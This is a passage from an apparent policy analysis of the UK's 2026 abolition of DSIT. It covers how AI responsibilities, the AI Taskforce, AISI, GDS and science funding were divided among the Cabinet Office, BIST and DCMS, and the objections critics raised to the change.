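Staff and budgets tend to move even later. GDS's staff took eleven months to appear in DSIT's staff numbers. This time the government had to divide a whole department's workforce among three others, and Computer Weekly expected job losses in some teams. Parliament had already approved DSIT's budget for 2026–27. It normally approves changes to departmental budgets towards the end of the financial year, so it was likely to formally divide the money in early 2027.

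At the end of November, when AISI's directors published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the footer of the institute's web page still described it as part of DSIT. This is more likely to reflect an outdated page than the institute's legal status.

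## What the AI minister controls, and the AI Taskforce

Narayan's full title is Minister of State (Minister for Artificial Intelligence). He holds the post jointly in the Cabinet Office, under Louise Haigh, and in BIST, where he is one of four ministers of state under Jonathan Reynolds. He attends cabinet but is not a full member.

Burnham could have given Narayan a higher rank without creating an AI department. *Ministerial Appointments* lists Bridget Phillipson as a full member of cabinet in her role as minister for women and equalities, reporting directly to the prime minister, although that post has no department. Narayan is not a full member and does not report directly to Burnham. But cabinet rank is only a rough guide to power. Emma Reynolds, the chief secretary to the Treasury, also attends cabinet without being a member, and her job is to control what other departments spend.

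### His list of duties

The government's page on the minister, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, divides his duties between the two departments. Nine belong to BIST:

- AI policy
- data infrastructure
- AI Growth Zones
- the UK AI research resource, which gives researchers access to powerful computers
- AI for science
- robotics
- semiconductors
- Sovereign AI
- AI innovation and adoption across the economy

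The other five belong to the Cabinet Office:

- AI strategy
- the AI Taskforce
- AISI
- the AI Economics Institute, shared with the Treasury
- public sector adoption of AI

His old brief at DSIT had six entries, according to *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*. The table shows what happened to each.

| Duty at DSIT | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Opportunities | No entry of that name, but several BIST entries cover similar ground, such as AI Growth Zones and adoption across the economy |
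| AI Security Institute | Still his, now in the Cabinet Office |
| Intellectual Property Office | In BIST, but not on his list |
| Semiconductors | Still his, now in BIST |
| Tech for Growth | No entry of that name |
| Online Safety | Moved to DCMS, under Lisa Nandy |

The clearest addition is public sector adoption, which Ian Murray used to handle. Other entries are newly listed but not new work for Narayan, who was already defending AI Growth Zones and the sovereign AI fund to MPs in early July and telling them about the AI Economics Institute. The new list also puts Sovereign AI in BIST, a question the government left open when it closed DSIT.

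The split between "AI policy" in BIST and "AI Strategy" in the Cabinet Office is harder to interpret because the page defines neither term. Strategy may mean the plan for the whole of government, and policy may mean the rules and support for companies. Even so, either department could be responsible for a question like whether to legislate on advanced AI.

### What belongs to other ministers

Narayan can take decisions on these subjects as far as Haigh and Reynolds let him. The consultancy Dods Political Intelligence points out that the two senior ministers keep ultimate control of their departments' spending and priorities.

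Reynolds probably matters most for funding, because BIST handles the areas that tend to be expensive, including computing, chips and investment in AI companies. *Oli Tao*, a profile from Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy, describes a senior private secretary who covers AI for both Reynolds and Narayan and works across their two departments. Private secretaries manage the flow of papers and advice to a minister. Sharing an official should help the two ministers coordinate, and it suggests that Reynolds takes some interest in AI himself instead of leaving it all to Narayan.

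Haigh is responsible for the Cabinet Office half of the brief, but she also runs No. 10 North and the government's devolution programme.

Nandy is responsible for most of what people usually call "digital". Penketh, writing for BCS, the professional body for computing, also lists digital inclusion and skills among the duties that Nandy's department took from DSIT. Her duties overlap with Narayan's in at least one area. He is responsible for getting public bodies to use AI, but she is in charge of GDS, whose teams build many of the tools.

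Narayan still talks about online harms, though any further decisions on online safety are Nandy's. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for announcing the social media ban for under-16s. He said he was working "hand in glove" with Nandy on new harms.

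The Treasury has also made the largest announcements about AI money since July. On 31 August, it and the Cabinet Office launched a £100 million competition for British AI start-ups that could help fix public services (HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026)). On 24 October the chancellor, John Healey, announced a larger package ahead of the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) names Narayan and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, alongside him. The package included £120 million for AISI, £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund and £165 million for biosecurity, according to Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026).

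AISI and Sovereign AI are both among Narayan's responsibilities, so he benefited from the package. Chancellors normally announce Budget money themselves, so the announcement doesn't show who argued for it.

### The AI Taskforce

The government launched the AI Taskforce on 24 July, four days after Narayan's appointment, and made Patrick Vallance its chair. According to the press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the Taskforce's "fundamental purpose" is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy. It also leads AI adoption across the public sector. The release describes the intended results broadly, as better public services and more growth and prosperity across the country.

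The Taskforce is in the OPMC, "based with" Haigh. According to the release, AISI is moving there too. This is another case of officials using the names OPMC and Cabinet Office loosely.

Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. They concluded from it that an "empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can achieve extraordinary results. Narayan promised to work with Vallance with the same urgency (Markson, 2026, *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*).

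As chief scientific adviser, Vallance helped to set up the Vaccine Taskforce, but the venture capitalist Kate Bingham chaired it while it chose and bought the vaccines. The release slightly overstates his role when it says he is best known for leading it.

A bigger weakness in the comparison is that the Vaccine Taskforce had one main job, to get working vaccines to Britain quickly, and everyone could see whether it had succeeded. The AI Taskforce has to improve public services, raise growth and direct a strategy that involves every department. A small team close to the prime minister can speed up a purchase, but it's less clear that it can get hundreds of hospitals, councils and agencies to change how they work, because most of them don't answer to the prime minister's office.

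Sunak's government also used this model for its 2023 taskforce, which it launched with a budget and delegated authority. The 2026 release mentions neither, and gives no staff numbers, list of members or date for a plan.

### Who reports to whom

Several people have a claim to be in charge of the Taskforce. According to the release, Narayan "will lead" it, but it reports both to him and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary. Vallance, as chair, reports directly to Burnham. Haigh is the senior minister in the building, but the release doesn't include her in the reporting lines.

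On 10 August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott had also been appointed to lead the taskforce. He is a director general, the civil service rank below permanent secretary, and presumably runs the unit from day to day. His appointment kept some continuity with DSIT, where he had been interim director general for AI since August 2025, in charge of AI opportunities and AISI, according to *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. He was also a founding director of AISI, and he had worked in the prime minister's private office and led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's COVID Taskforce.

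Narayan can instruct officials on policy, because civil servants work for ministers. Romeo is responsible for the staff, and a junior minister can't easily overrule her on who works where. Vallance left the government in July, so he has no ministerial powers and can't commit public money, but he can go to the prime minister without anyone's permission.

Suppose Vallance wanted the Taskforce to concentrate on hospitals, and Narayan wanted it to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Narayan could tell Ilott to start work on cyberattacks. Vallance could then complain to Burnham, who would have to choose between them or ask Haigh to decide. That works well enough if the prime minister has time for AI, but if he doesn't, Ilott's staff could spend weeks following two sets of priorities. An argument about money would probably go to Haigh, Reynolds or the Treasury instead.

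The roles are more divided than in 2023, when Ian Hogarth had both access and authority. Burnham has given that access to Vallance, while the authority now lies mostly with Narayan and Romeo.

Dods Political Intelligence thinks the structure could usefully combine a minister, a scientist and the head of the civil service, but warns of "overlapping centres of influence" unless the government says who controls the Taskforce's budget, officials and final decisions. The Institute for Government also found the exact split of responsibilities unclear among the ministers who inherited DSIT's work, and thought Vallance's appointment added further complexity.

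Much may depend on how well Narayan and Vallance get on. They were ministers together in DSIT for ten months, which should help. Vallance also chairs the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor, so he may leave a good deal to Narayan.

### The prime minister's AI adviser

The fact sheet on the reorganisation said a prime ministerial adviser on AI would support the Taskforce. Burnham already had an AI adviser, Jade Leung, who was also AISI's chief technology officer. She took the job under Starmer and originally reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*).

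Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Burnham lost his own adviser as a result, and the government said it would appoint a new one "in due course".

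Burnham was still looking for an AI adviser on 22 October, according to a Guardian report summarised in EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). The adviser would help the government prepare for AI's effects on work, especially on the junior professional jobs that new graduates usually take. They would also advise Burnham on the most advanced AI systems and on using AI in public services. They would join the No. 10 policy unit, which had several other vacancies after Starmer's departure.

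The vacancy probably made Narayan and Vallance more important for a while, because Burnham had fewer people of his own to ask about AI. It also left him without a full-time specialist in No. 10 to judge between them if they disagreed.

### A seat at the table, or power?

Narayan's supporters think access to cabinet matters a lot. He told reporters that Burnham's invitation was "a sign of his deep commitment to AI’s importance", according to The Next Web's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud computing company Civo, also welcomed the minister's direct access to cabinet decisions in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. Times Higher Education's *Editor’s note* (2026) argues more generally that ministers' clout and ability matter more than how departments are structured.

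The main argument against this is that AI was already represented in cabinet by Liz Kendall, a full member who ran a department with its own budget and treated AI as a priority. Dods Political Intelligence therefore distinguishes Narayan's promotion from the standing of AI. It cites Tom Skinner, a former special adviser, who argued that the AI minister could end up as a "first mate" to a secretary of state instead of a captain.

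I would put more weight on this objection than the headlines about a "first cabinet-level AI minister" did.

That label describes his title accurately, but no full cabinet member now has AI as a leading subject. Haigh and Reynolds both have much wider briefs. Narayan is clearly in a stronger position than he was in DSIT, with a higher rank, a role in the public sector and a regular chance to speak to every secretary of state.

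The value of his closeness to No. 10 depends on the prime minister's interest in AI, which was uncertain at first. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, noted that few of Burnham's stated priorities (the cost of living, devolution and social care) seemed to involve technology. Starmer, by contrast, had repeatedly tied his plans for growth to AI.

By the autumn Burnham was paying more attention to AI. Narayan said in his October speech that the prime minister had made AI a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

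Narayan's explanation of why he attends cabinet has changed. In July he said it was so that Britain could "reindustrialise with AI", protect the country and support public services. In October he linked the seat to the government's first duty, keeping the country safe. The October explanation fits his powers better in one respect, because AISI is among his responsibilities and needs relatively little from other departments, while reindustrialising with AI would require Reynolds's budget, the Treasury's agreement and a lot of electricity.

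Akin names France and Canada as the G7 members that created senior AI posts before the UK. Canada gave its minister a higher rank than Narayan's. Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation in May 2025, with full cabinet membership. Like Narayan, Solomon had no department of his own and relied on officials in the industry department, which another minister led. But his title combined AI with digital policy, most of which Burnham gave to Nandy in the UK.

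## Objections to the division of DSIT

Several people in the technology industry welcomed Narayan's promotion, but few praised the closure of DSIT. Universities also disliked the closure, at least at first. Critics mainly predicted that science and technology would get less attention inside bigger departments, and that the reorganisation would take up about a year of officials' time.

### Universities and technology companies

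The objections began before the government had confirmed its plans. Over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, the press reported that the business department would probably absorb DSIT, and Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) gathered the reactions. The critics were responding to this reported merger, which was simpler than the three-way split Burnham later announced.

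Adam Tickell, vice-chancellor of the University of Birmingham, feared that universities and research would become "a small cog in a large DBT wheel". He thought DSIT and UKRI's emphasis on turning research into companies was already producing results. The article connects his remark to a record four-year, £38 billion science settlement.

Vivienne Stern, who runs Universities UK, which represents vice-chancellors, said a business department would face "immense pressure to move more of the budget towards today’s priorities". Research can take decades to pay off, while a struggling steelworks may need money immediately. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, similarly expected science, AI and innovation to lose out to steel, workers' rights and industrial strategy, in City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*.

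The worry is reasonable, since UKRI's budget is by far the largest sum Reynolds gained. But DSIT's secretaries of state had not always put science first. Times Higher Education describes Peter Kyle and Liz Kendall as increasingly focused on AI and social media harm, while people in the sector saw Patrick Vallance as the minister driving science policy.

Technology figures were more concerned about lost time. Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Starmer on AI, called the closure "a big mistake" because it would tie up the most senior science and technology officials at a critical moment. Julian David of techUK and Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, which both lobby for technology companies, called it the "wrong change at the wrong time" in a joint letter. They expected it to slow AISI, the Sovereign AI Fund, GDS and UKRI.

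Ian Hogarth, by then the chair of AISI, wrote that reorganisations "basically distract departments for a year". An unnamed source had said that DSIT was not "firing on all cylinders", and Hogarth asked which department the source was comparing it with. He thought DSIT was visibly producing results, and listed AISI, the AI hardware plan, the sovereign AI fund and ARIA. ARIA is a doubtful example, because Parliament passed the Act creating it in 2022, before DSIT existed.

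Hogarth chaired AISI and Clifford chaired ARIA. DSIT funded both bodies, so neither man was neutral, but they were better placed than most people to know what work a reorganisation would interrupt.

Universities became more positive within days. By 23 July Tickell was "enthusiastic about the future", according to the editor's note in Times Higher Education. The editor's first explanation was that universities were going along with their new funders, encouraged by Reynolds, who had courted university leaders by inviting them to his first outside engagement. A better reason was that a larger department might have more influence in cabinet. Another was that research and business fit together well if ministers mainly want research to support their industrial strategy.

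In its *Statement on HM Government Changes* (2026), the university group Research Plus regretted losing Vallance as science minister and hoped that Reynolds would bring "a new period of stability", but it didn't criticise DSIT's closure.

I wouldn't read much into this, because universities depend on BIST for research money and had little to gain from fighting a decision Burnham had already made. The editor's note still called the creation and scrapping of DSIT a waste of time. It also raised questions that may matter more to universities than the department's name, such as whether ministers would concentrate research in fewer institutions or let mayors decide some of the funding.

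Technology groups conceded less. Hallas told City AM that DSIT's abolition was "clearly a bad thing", but that if anyone in cabinet could make up for it, Narayan could. He accepted that AI policy was moving closer to the centre of government, but doubted whether three departments could deliver what one had been doing.

In *The abolition of a department*, the former Conservative cabinet minister John Redwood (2026) gave the closure "one cheer". He would have given more if he had expected lower overheads, but he suspected that the same tasks and posts would reappear in other departments. The government had not promised any savings, so he may well be right.

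### Whose idea was it?

People familiar with the discussions told City AM that the decision began inside the Cabinet Office and Burnham's team then approved it. Johnson seemed to attribute the decision to the cabinet secretary. He said senior civil servants had been "a bit annoyed" since 2024, when Kyle took GDS and two other digital teams out of the Cabinet Office. No. 10 and DSIT refused to comment.

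This explanation is plausible, but the outcome only partly fits it. If officials wanted to recover the teams that Kyle took, they failed, because GDS went to DCMS. The Cabinet Office did gain AI strategy and AISI, but neither had been among those teams.

### The House of Lords, 21 July

The Commons had already adjourned for the summer when Burnham took office (Hansard Society, *Parliament Matters Bulletin*, 2026), so in his first week only the House of Lords could question ministers in the chamber.

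Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked about DSIT's abolition in a Private Notice Question, the Lords procedure for raising an urgent matter at short notice. The press called it an urgent question, the term for the Commons equivalent. According to the Lords Whips' *Oral Questions* (2026), he asked what assessment the government had made of the abolition and what it would mean for AISI, the Sovereign AI Fund, GDS and UKRI.

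Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, a junior Cabinet Office minister, answered for the government. Her general defence was that science and technology should not be "an isolated issue" and that the changes would make government "more coherent, agile and effective". One peer called the reorganisation a "phenomenal waste of time".

According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, she told peers where each body would go, including the Sovereign AI Unit, which was moving to BIST. The government's fact sheet, published the next day, gave no destination for the unit.

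Anderson also confirmed that UKRI would keep its £9.22 billion research and development budget. DSIT had already requested almost the same amount, £9.25 billion of capital, for UKRI for 2026–27, so she was promising no new money. Her assurance doesn't answer Stern's objection, which was about how a business department would divide its budget in later years.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party), said any reorganisation like this would take 12 months. He called that "an eternity in AI", equivalent to three generations of frontier models (the most advanced systems). He asked for reassurance that AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit could keep up their momentum during an "unnecessary transition period".

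His calculation matters most for AISI, which tries to test new models before companies release them. If officials were distracted for even four months, the institute could miss a whole generation of models. Anderson agreed that technology was moving faster than ever, and said this was why the government would have a dedicated minister attending cabinet. But Narayan's attendance at cabinet doesn't shorten the time officials need to move staff, contracts and computer systems. In the answers Computer Weekly reports, Anderson neither disputed the 12 months nor offered a shorter timetable.

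Lord Dixon, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether the government was reorganising in order to concentrate on areas where Britain had an advantage, or would go on trying to lead in everything. He said the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year, and Britain's spending would be roughly 0.3% of that (£1.5 billion). The comparison is rough, since it sets a country's spending against the investment plans of the world's richest companies.

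Anderson replied that using technology to fuel economic growth was a priority. When asked more about AI, she said that AI, science and technology would be central to all eight of the government's priority industrial sectors. If she meant this as an answer to Dixon, it was closer to "everything". Narayan had been more specific two weeks earlier, telling MPs that Britain would compete in selected areas of research.

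She also described the government's aim as "AI-enhanced re-industrialisation" and conceded that ministers often "use the words AI as short speak for tech or science". These remarks are unlikely to have reassured physicists and biologists who feared becoming an afterthought.

In her reported answers, Anderson gave no date for completing the transfers, no estimate of their cost, and no explanation of who would settle disagreements between the three departments. Peers could not hold her to those answers for long because within about a week she had moved to the Northern Ireland Office, according to the Institute for Government.

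### Lord Holmes on testing and promoting AI

Peers returned to the subject later that week in a debate on digital sovereignty. In his speech, *Digital and Technology Policy*, Holmes objected that ministers would now have to coordinate AI sovereignty and digital infrastructure across departments, whereas DSIT had overseen both.

His most interesting objection was that AISI was joining an office that was also responsible for getting the public sector to use more AI. He thought that one group should not both test a technology and promote it. For example, if AISI found a serious weakness in a model that the AI Taskforce was about to introduce in hospitals, publishing the finding would embarrass colleagues in the same office.

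Holmes somewhat overstated the change, though. DSIT had already housed both AISI and the teams building AI tools for government, and its ministers promoted AI enthusiastically. The division partly separated the two, because the builders moved to DCMS with GDS. But AISI and public sector adoption are now more closely linked at ministerial level, because Narayan is responsible for both and will hear AISI's warnings while wanting the rollout to succeed.

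Ministers had said that AI was relevant to every area of policy, so Holmes also asked why they would not pass an AI law that covered every sector. They were already taking that approach to cybersecurity, with a bill he supported in principle.

### The Commons committees

Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to Reynolds on 22 July, before the Commons returned. According to Beyond the Vote, he asked for a full list of BIST's policy areas, teams and ministers, including any ministers it shared with other departments. He also asked where its headquarters would be and whether it would open new regional offices.

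The letter's requests about money were probably its most useful part. Byrne asked for BIST's budget in all four of the Treasury's categories, which separate day-to-day spending from investment, and limits fixed in advance from costs that are harder to control. He also asked about liabilities inherited from DSIT, and for a commitment to keep publishing a clear explanation of the department's budget requests. With those figures, MPs could see whether BIST was moving research money to other uses, as Stern feared.

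Reynolds does not appear to have published a reply to Byrne. He, Haigh and Nandy sent a joint letter to Chi Onwurah's science committee on 8 September, 18 days after the deadline she had set.

Onwurah saw merit in the idea behind the changes, but warned of "overloading departments that may lack capacity to give them the attention they need". Trendall (2026), in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, cites recent evidence for her concern. Her committee had studied the July 2024 transfer of GDS to DSIT and found that the resulting operational delays and shifting priorities had "hamstrung delivery" of the government's plan for digital services. Before Burnham moved GDS elsewhere, the committee had decided not to recommend returning it to the Cabinet Office, where it thought GDS belonged, because another change at that stage of the parliament seemed unrealistic.

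In early August she said that a minister needed to be clearly responsible for issues such as cuts at the Jodrell Bank observatory and the "Hugging Face breakout", an AI security incident named after a company that hosts AI models.

The reorganisation also threatened her committee, because Commons committees normally mirror government departments. The September changes cut its official remit to the Government Office for Science, a change that Research Agenda described as a return to the position before DSIT existed.

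The committee has carried on much as before. Onwurah had obtained assurances that its work would continue, and the renamed Science and Technology Committee lists nine current inquiries. Its work extends beyond one small office, and its recent witnesses include an education minister and health department officials.

Formal responsibility still matters when a committee wants to examine a budget or question a reluctant minister. Byrne's committee, which now scrutinises BIST, has to cover UKRI alongside trade, employment rights and the rest of industrial policy. AISI is in the Cabinet Office, outside both committees' official remits. Research Agenda reported in early September that MPs were pressing for scrutiny of both AISI and ARIA.

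Onwurah's committee held a hearing on the closure on 15 September. The notice for it, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *15 September 2026* (2026), lists six witnesses in three pairs:

- Simon Kaye of the think tank Re:State and Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, on how government works
- Alicia Greated of the Campaign for Science and Engineering and Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, for science
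- Laura Gilbert of the Tony Blair Institute and Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, for AI and start-ups

MPs planned to ask about the AI Taskforce, the consequences for UKRI and the general effects of splitting DSIT's work. The committee held a single session, outside any formal inquiry, and no minister appeared. It published the transcripts but no report, so the government had no recommendations to accept or reject.

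### The Institute for Government's case

Dunlop makes the most developed argument against the closure. She thinks DSIT was finally becoming effective after more than three years of work to build it up, and that Burnham wasted that progress.

Part of her case is that the division weakens the government's focus on science and technology. DSIT showed people in Britain and abroad that the government took these subjects seriously. It could consider AI "in the round", alongside other new technologies, telecoms networks and the government's own digital services. Three departments now share that work, and each has many other responsibilities. Narayan divides his time between two of them, neither of which includes GDS or its AI developers.

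She also objects to the disruption. Civil servants don't know where they will work or for whom, and companies and research institutions lose the contacts they had built up. She argues that if Burnham thought DSIT was too weak, he should have given it more support.

The government could reply that a permanently better structure might justify temporary disruption. Dunlop approves of the 2023 reorganisation that created DSIT, which also disrupted several departments. The disagreement is therefore about whether the new arrangement is better, and she says it is hard to see why it would be. Ministers point to closer links between research and business, which Reynolds told BBC radio would help Britain make money from its inventions. That may be true for research, but it doesn't explain why digital policy and AI had to move as well.

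Dunlop warns that a reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, citing a 2019 study by her colleagues Tim Durrant and Gemma Tetlow. The study's estimates of direct costs and lost productivity for a new department total only about £49 million, so the larger figure must include other costs or be for a much bigger reorganisation.

Some of the costs, such as new computer systems, are obvious. Lost productivity is harder to see because it isn't billed. For example, if each of DSIT's 4,302 staff cost £75,000 a year, including pensions and office space, and lost a fifth of their working time for six months, the government would pay about £32 million for work it didn't receive.

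Pay rises could cost more than a new computer system in the long run, because the system is mostly a one-off expense and the rises continue for as long as the posts exist. Departments set their own pay for most grades, so a merger can put two people in the same job on different salaries. The usual remedy is to raise the lower one. Giving 4,000 people an extra £3,000 each would cost £12 million a year, or £120 million over ten years.

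The government has not published an estimate of the cost of closing DSIT, which will depend heavily on how the three departments handle pay. Even £100 million would be small compared with UKRI's annual budget of more than £9 billion, so poor decisions about research funding could easily cost more than the closure.

### Continuity and delay since July

Ministers changed less than the departments did. The Institute for Government found that all of BIST's ministers except Anas Sarwar, a new Lords minister, had come from DSIT or the old business department. Reynolds had been business secretary from July 2024 to September 2025. Burnham kept Ian Murray as a minister of state in DCMS, and Narayan kept responsibility for AI.

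In the Cabinet Office, by contrast, all eight ministers were new to their posts, although one, Dan Jarvis, had worked in the department before. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and AISI, so Narayan himself provides most of the ministerial continuity on those subjects. The think tank also warned that officials faced much more upheaval than ministers, and officials do most of the work that critics feared would slow down.

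The clearest early delay was in science. Two weeks after the announcement, BIST was still refusing to confirm who the science minister was, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). A Labour Party account on LinkedIn had named Chris McDonald, but universities had no formal confirmation while researchers were trying to find out about the cuts at Jodrell Bank. By 10 September McDonald was setting out the government's innovation priorities, so the worst of the confusion at ministerial level lasted weeks rather than months.

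Work on AI moved faster, and the AI Taskforce had a chair and a director general within about three weeks. Tarassenko's prediction of a lost year looks too pessimistic for the most visible AI work. It may be more accurate for staff transfers, pay and computer systems, which usually take longest and attract the least attention. The GDS move in 2024 took eleven months to complete in law, close to his estimate.

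It is too early to judge the prediction that science will lose out inside BIST, because ministers agreed the four-year science settlement before DSIT closed. The next settlement, which Reynolds or his successor will negotiate, will be a better test.

Legislation has also continued. The Institute for Government expected BIST to inherit six bills from its two predecessors. Baroness Lloyd spoke for the government on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 14 July, before the break-up, and again on 1 and 7 September, according to the parliamentary archive Westminster Brief.

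At the September sittings, peers asked Lloyd why the government wanted to give one power to either a secretary of state or the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the title Haigh holds as head of the Cabinet Office. She replied that it was "to anticipate any unforeseen machinery of government changes".

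## Digital services and public sector AI after the division

In the first half of 2026, GDS ran the government's main digital services and was responsible for getting public bodies to use AI. Ian Murray, the DSIT minister in charge, presented this as progress, telling MPs in a written answer in March that the government had "united digital, data, and AI teams into one centre" (*Electronic Government*, Murray, 2026). In May, *Government Departments* (Lloyd, 2026) still described GDS as the "digital centre of government", whose job included widening the use of AI.

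Burnham separated digital services from AI adoption in July. GDS and the Incubator for AI (i.AI) moved to DCMS, while AI adoption went to the Cabinet Office.

Emily Middleton, one of the two directors general who run the Government Digital Service (GDS), worked on both sides of this divide. Until 19 July, according to GDS, she was responsible for public sector AI adoption as well as digital strategy, data, technical architecture and the service manual, the government's guide to designing online services. She kept a similar title after the move to DCMS, but in early December GDS's page did not describe her new role.

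The boundary between digital transformation and AI adoption is hard to draw. Penketh lists "digital transformation" among DCMS's responsibilities, but a department that uses AI to change how a service works is doing both. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026), a comment piece published nine days after the reshuffle, warned that the separation could make good decisions harder in an already complicated system.

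### An illustration: letters from the public

Suppose a department receives 20,000 letters and emails a month from the public and wants an AI tool that sorts them and drafts replies for officials to check.

| | Before 20 July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets policy on using AI | DSIT, mainly through GDS | Cabinet Office, with the AI Taskforce |
| Who builds or buys the tool | The department buys one, or i.AI (in DSIT) builds it | The department buys one, or i.AI (in DCMS) builds it |
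| Who sets standards | GDS, in DSIT | GDS, in DCMS |
| Who pays | Normally the department | Normally the department |

The pressure to adopt the tool now comes from the Cabinet Office. Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, is responsible for ensuring every department has an ambitious plan to use more AI, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK cabinet secretary responsibilities include developing ‘curious and engaged civil service’*. She also holds permanent secretaries to account for cutting back-office costs by at least 16% in real terms by 2029–30. A permanent secretary with 20,000 letters a month to answer would probably see the tool as a way to meet both demands.

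If the department decides to buy, it faces a long-standing weakness in government's ability to buy technology. In 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, found that large digital programmes often ran late and over budget because government was not an "intelligent customer". Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address long-standing digital procurement issues* reports that the MPs criticised the Government Commercial Function, the profession responsible for buying. They also doubted whether a centre of excellence for digital buying that DSIT was setting up could deliver the reforms.

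The standards matter because the letters may contain medical or financial details, and because a fluent reply can still be wrong. GDS had set up a panel to advise on such risks, with an independent chair, Jeni Tennison of the campaign group Connected by Data, and 14 other external members, including a trade union policy lead and the founder of Mumsnet. Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* says the panel's purpose is to advise DSIT's ministers and senior officials and to challenge the government's approach. The panel first met on 2 March 2026, less than five months before DSIT closed. If it continues as part of GDS, it will advise the people who build AI tools, while the ministers pressing departments to use them are in the Cabinet Office.

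Departments normally pay for their own software, and the July announcements didn't change that. If a tool saved a department ten minutes on each of about 20,000 letters a month, the department would gain about 3,300 working hours a month, roughly the time of two dozen staff, and would have a good reason to pay for the tool itself. The Cabinet Office has less influence over a department that doesn't expect to save money, unless it can contribute funding.

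The split would matter most if the AI Taskforce and GDS disagreed. The Taskforce might want the tool in use by spring, for example, while GDS found that it gave poor answers to people writing in Welsh. Before July, Middleton's job covered both adoption and standards, so she could have weighed one against the other. Now the Taskforce and GDS answer to different ministers, and a serious dispute would have to go to Louise Haigh and Lisa Nandy. The department could also wait for them to agree.

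### Whether the Cabinet Office can drive adoption

The government's published case for running AI adoption from the centre is short. In the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, ministers said the Cabinet Office would take the lead because of the "urgency" of transforming public services. The stronger argument is that permanent secretaries answer to Romeo for their AI plans and are more likely to act on her requests than on another department's.

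Dunlop doubts that this will be enough, because GDS "struggled to implement digital transformation from the Cabinet Office" before it moved to DSIT in 2024. Ball, however, thinks GDS succeeded in its early years, after 2011, because the Cabinet Office gave it the power to "strong-arm" reluctant departments. He describes GDS's new department, DCMS, as traditionally a "minnow" with little political clout.

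Both accounts can be right, because they mostly describe different periods. In 2019 the Commons science committee found that digital government had lost momentum after Francis Maude stopped being Cabinet Office minister in 2015. UKAuthority's *MPs call for shake up in digital government* reports that the MPs blamed weak political leadership and thought GDS lacked the authority to encourage change. GDS stayed in the Cabinet Office after Maude left, so being there was clearly not enough to maintain momentum. It seems to have needed a senior minister willing to argue with colleagues about their departments' websites.

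The 2026 arrangement is therefore risky, because it depends on how much attention Haigh and Burnham give to AI adoption. Maude had GDS's designers and engineers in his own department, whereas the Cabinet Office now has to rely on Nandy's department for them.

In a June 2026 report, Chi Onwurah's committee of MPs asked ministers to give GDS "clear political and technical leadership", Trendall reports. The committee would have preferred GDS to be in the Cabinet Office, but Burnham moved only responsibility for AI there.

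### The end of the national digital ID scheme

Starmer announced a national digital ID in September 2025, mainly to make it harder for people to work illegally. From October the Cabinet Office handled policy, legislation and strategic oversight (Markson, 2025, *Cabinet Office given responsibility for Digital ID policy*). Murray confirmed to MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the technology remained with GDS in DSIT. Two MPs, Josh Simons and James Frith, each served as DSIT's junior minister for digital ID in 2026.

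A petition against the plan drew nearly 3 million signatures, the second-most on Parliament's records, and critics worried about surveillance. Starmer backed away from making the ID compulsory but still planned to introduce a voluntary version across government services. Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee supported the change, but in *Rewiring the state* (2026) it still found the scheme's design, cost and scope uncertain.

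Burnham had opposed the compulsory version. On 18 July, two days before he became prime minister, his spokesperson said he would abandon the whole scheme (Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026)). The new government confirmed this at once, which left the Cabinet Office's planned bill without a purpose. Employers must still check that new staff have the right to work in the UK, according to AFP's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026).

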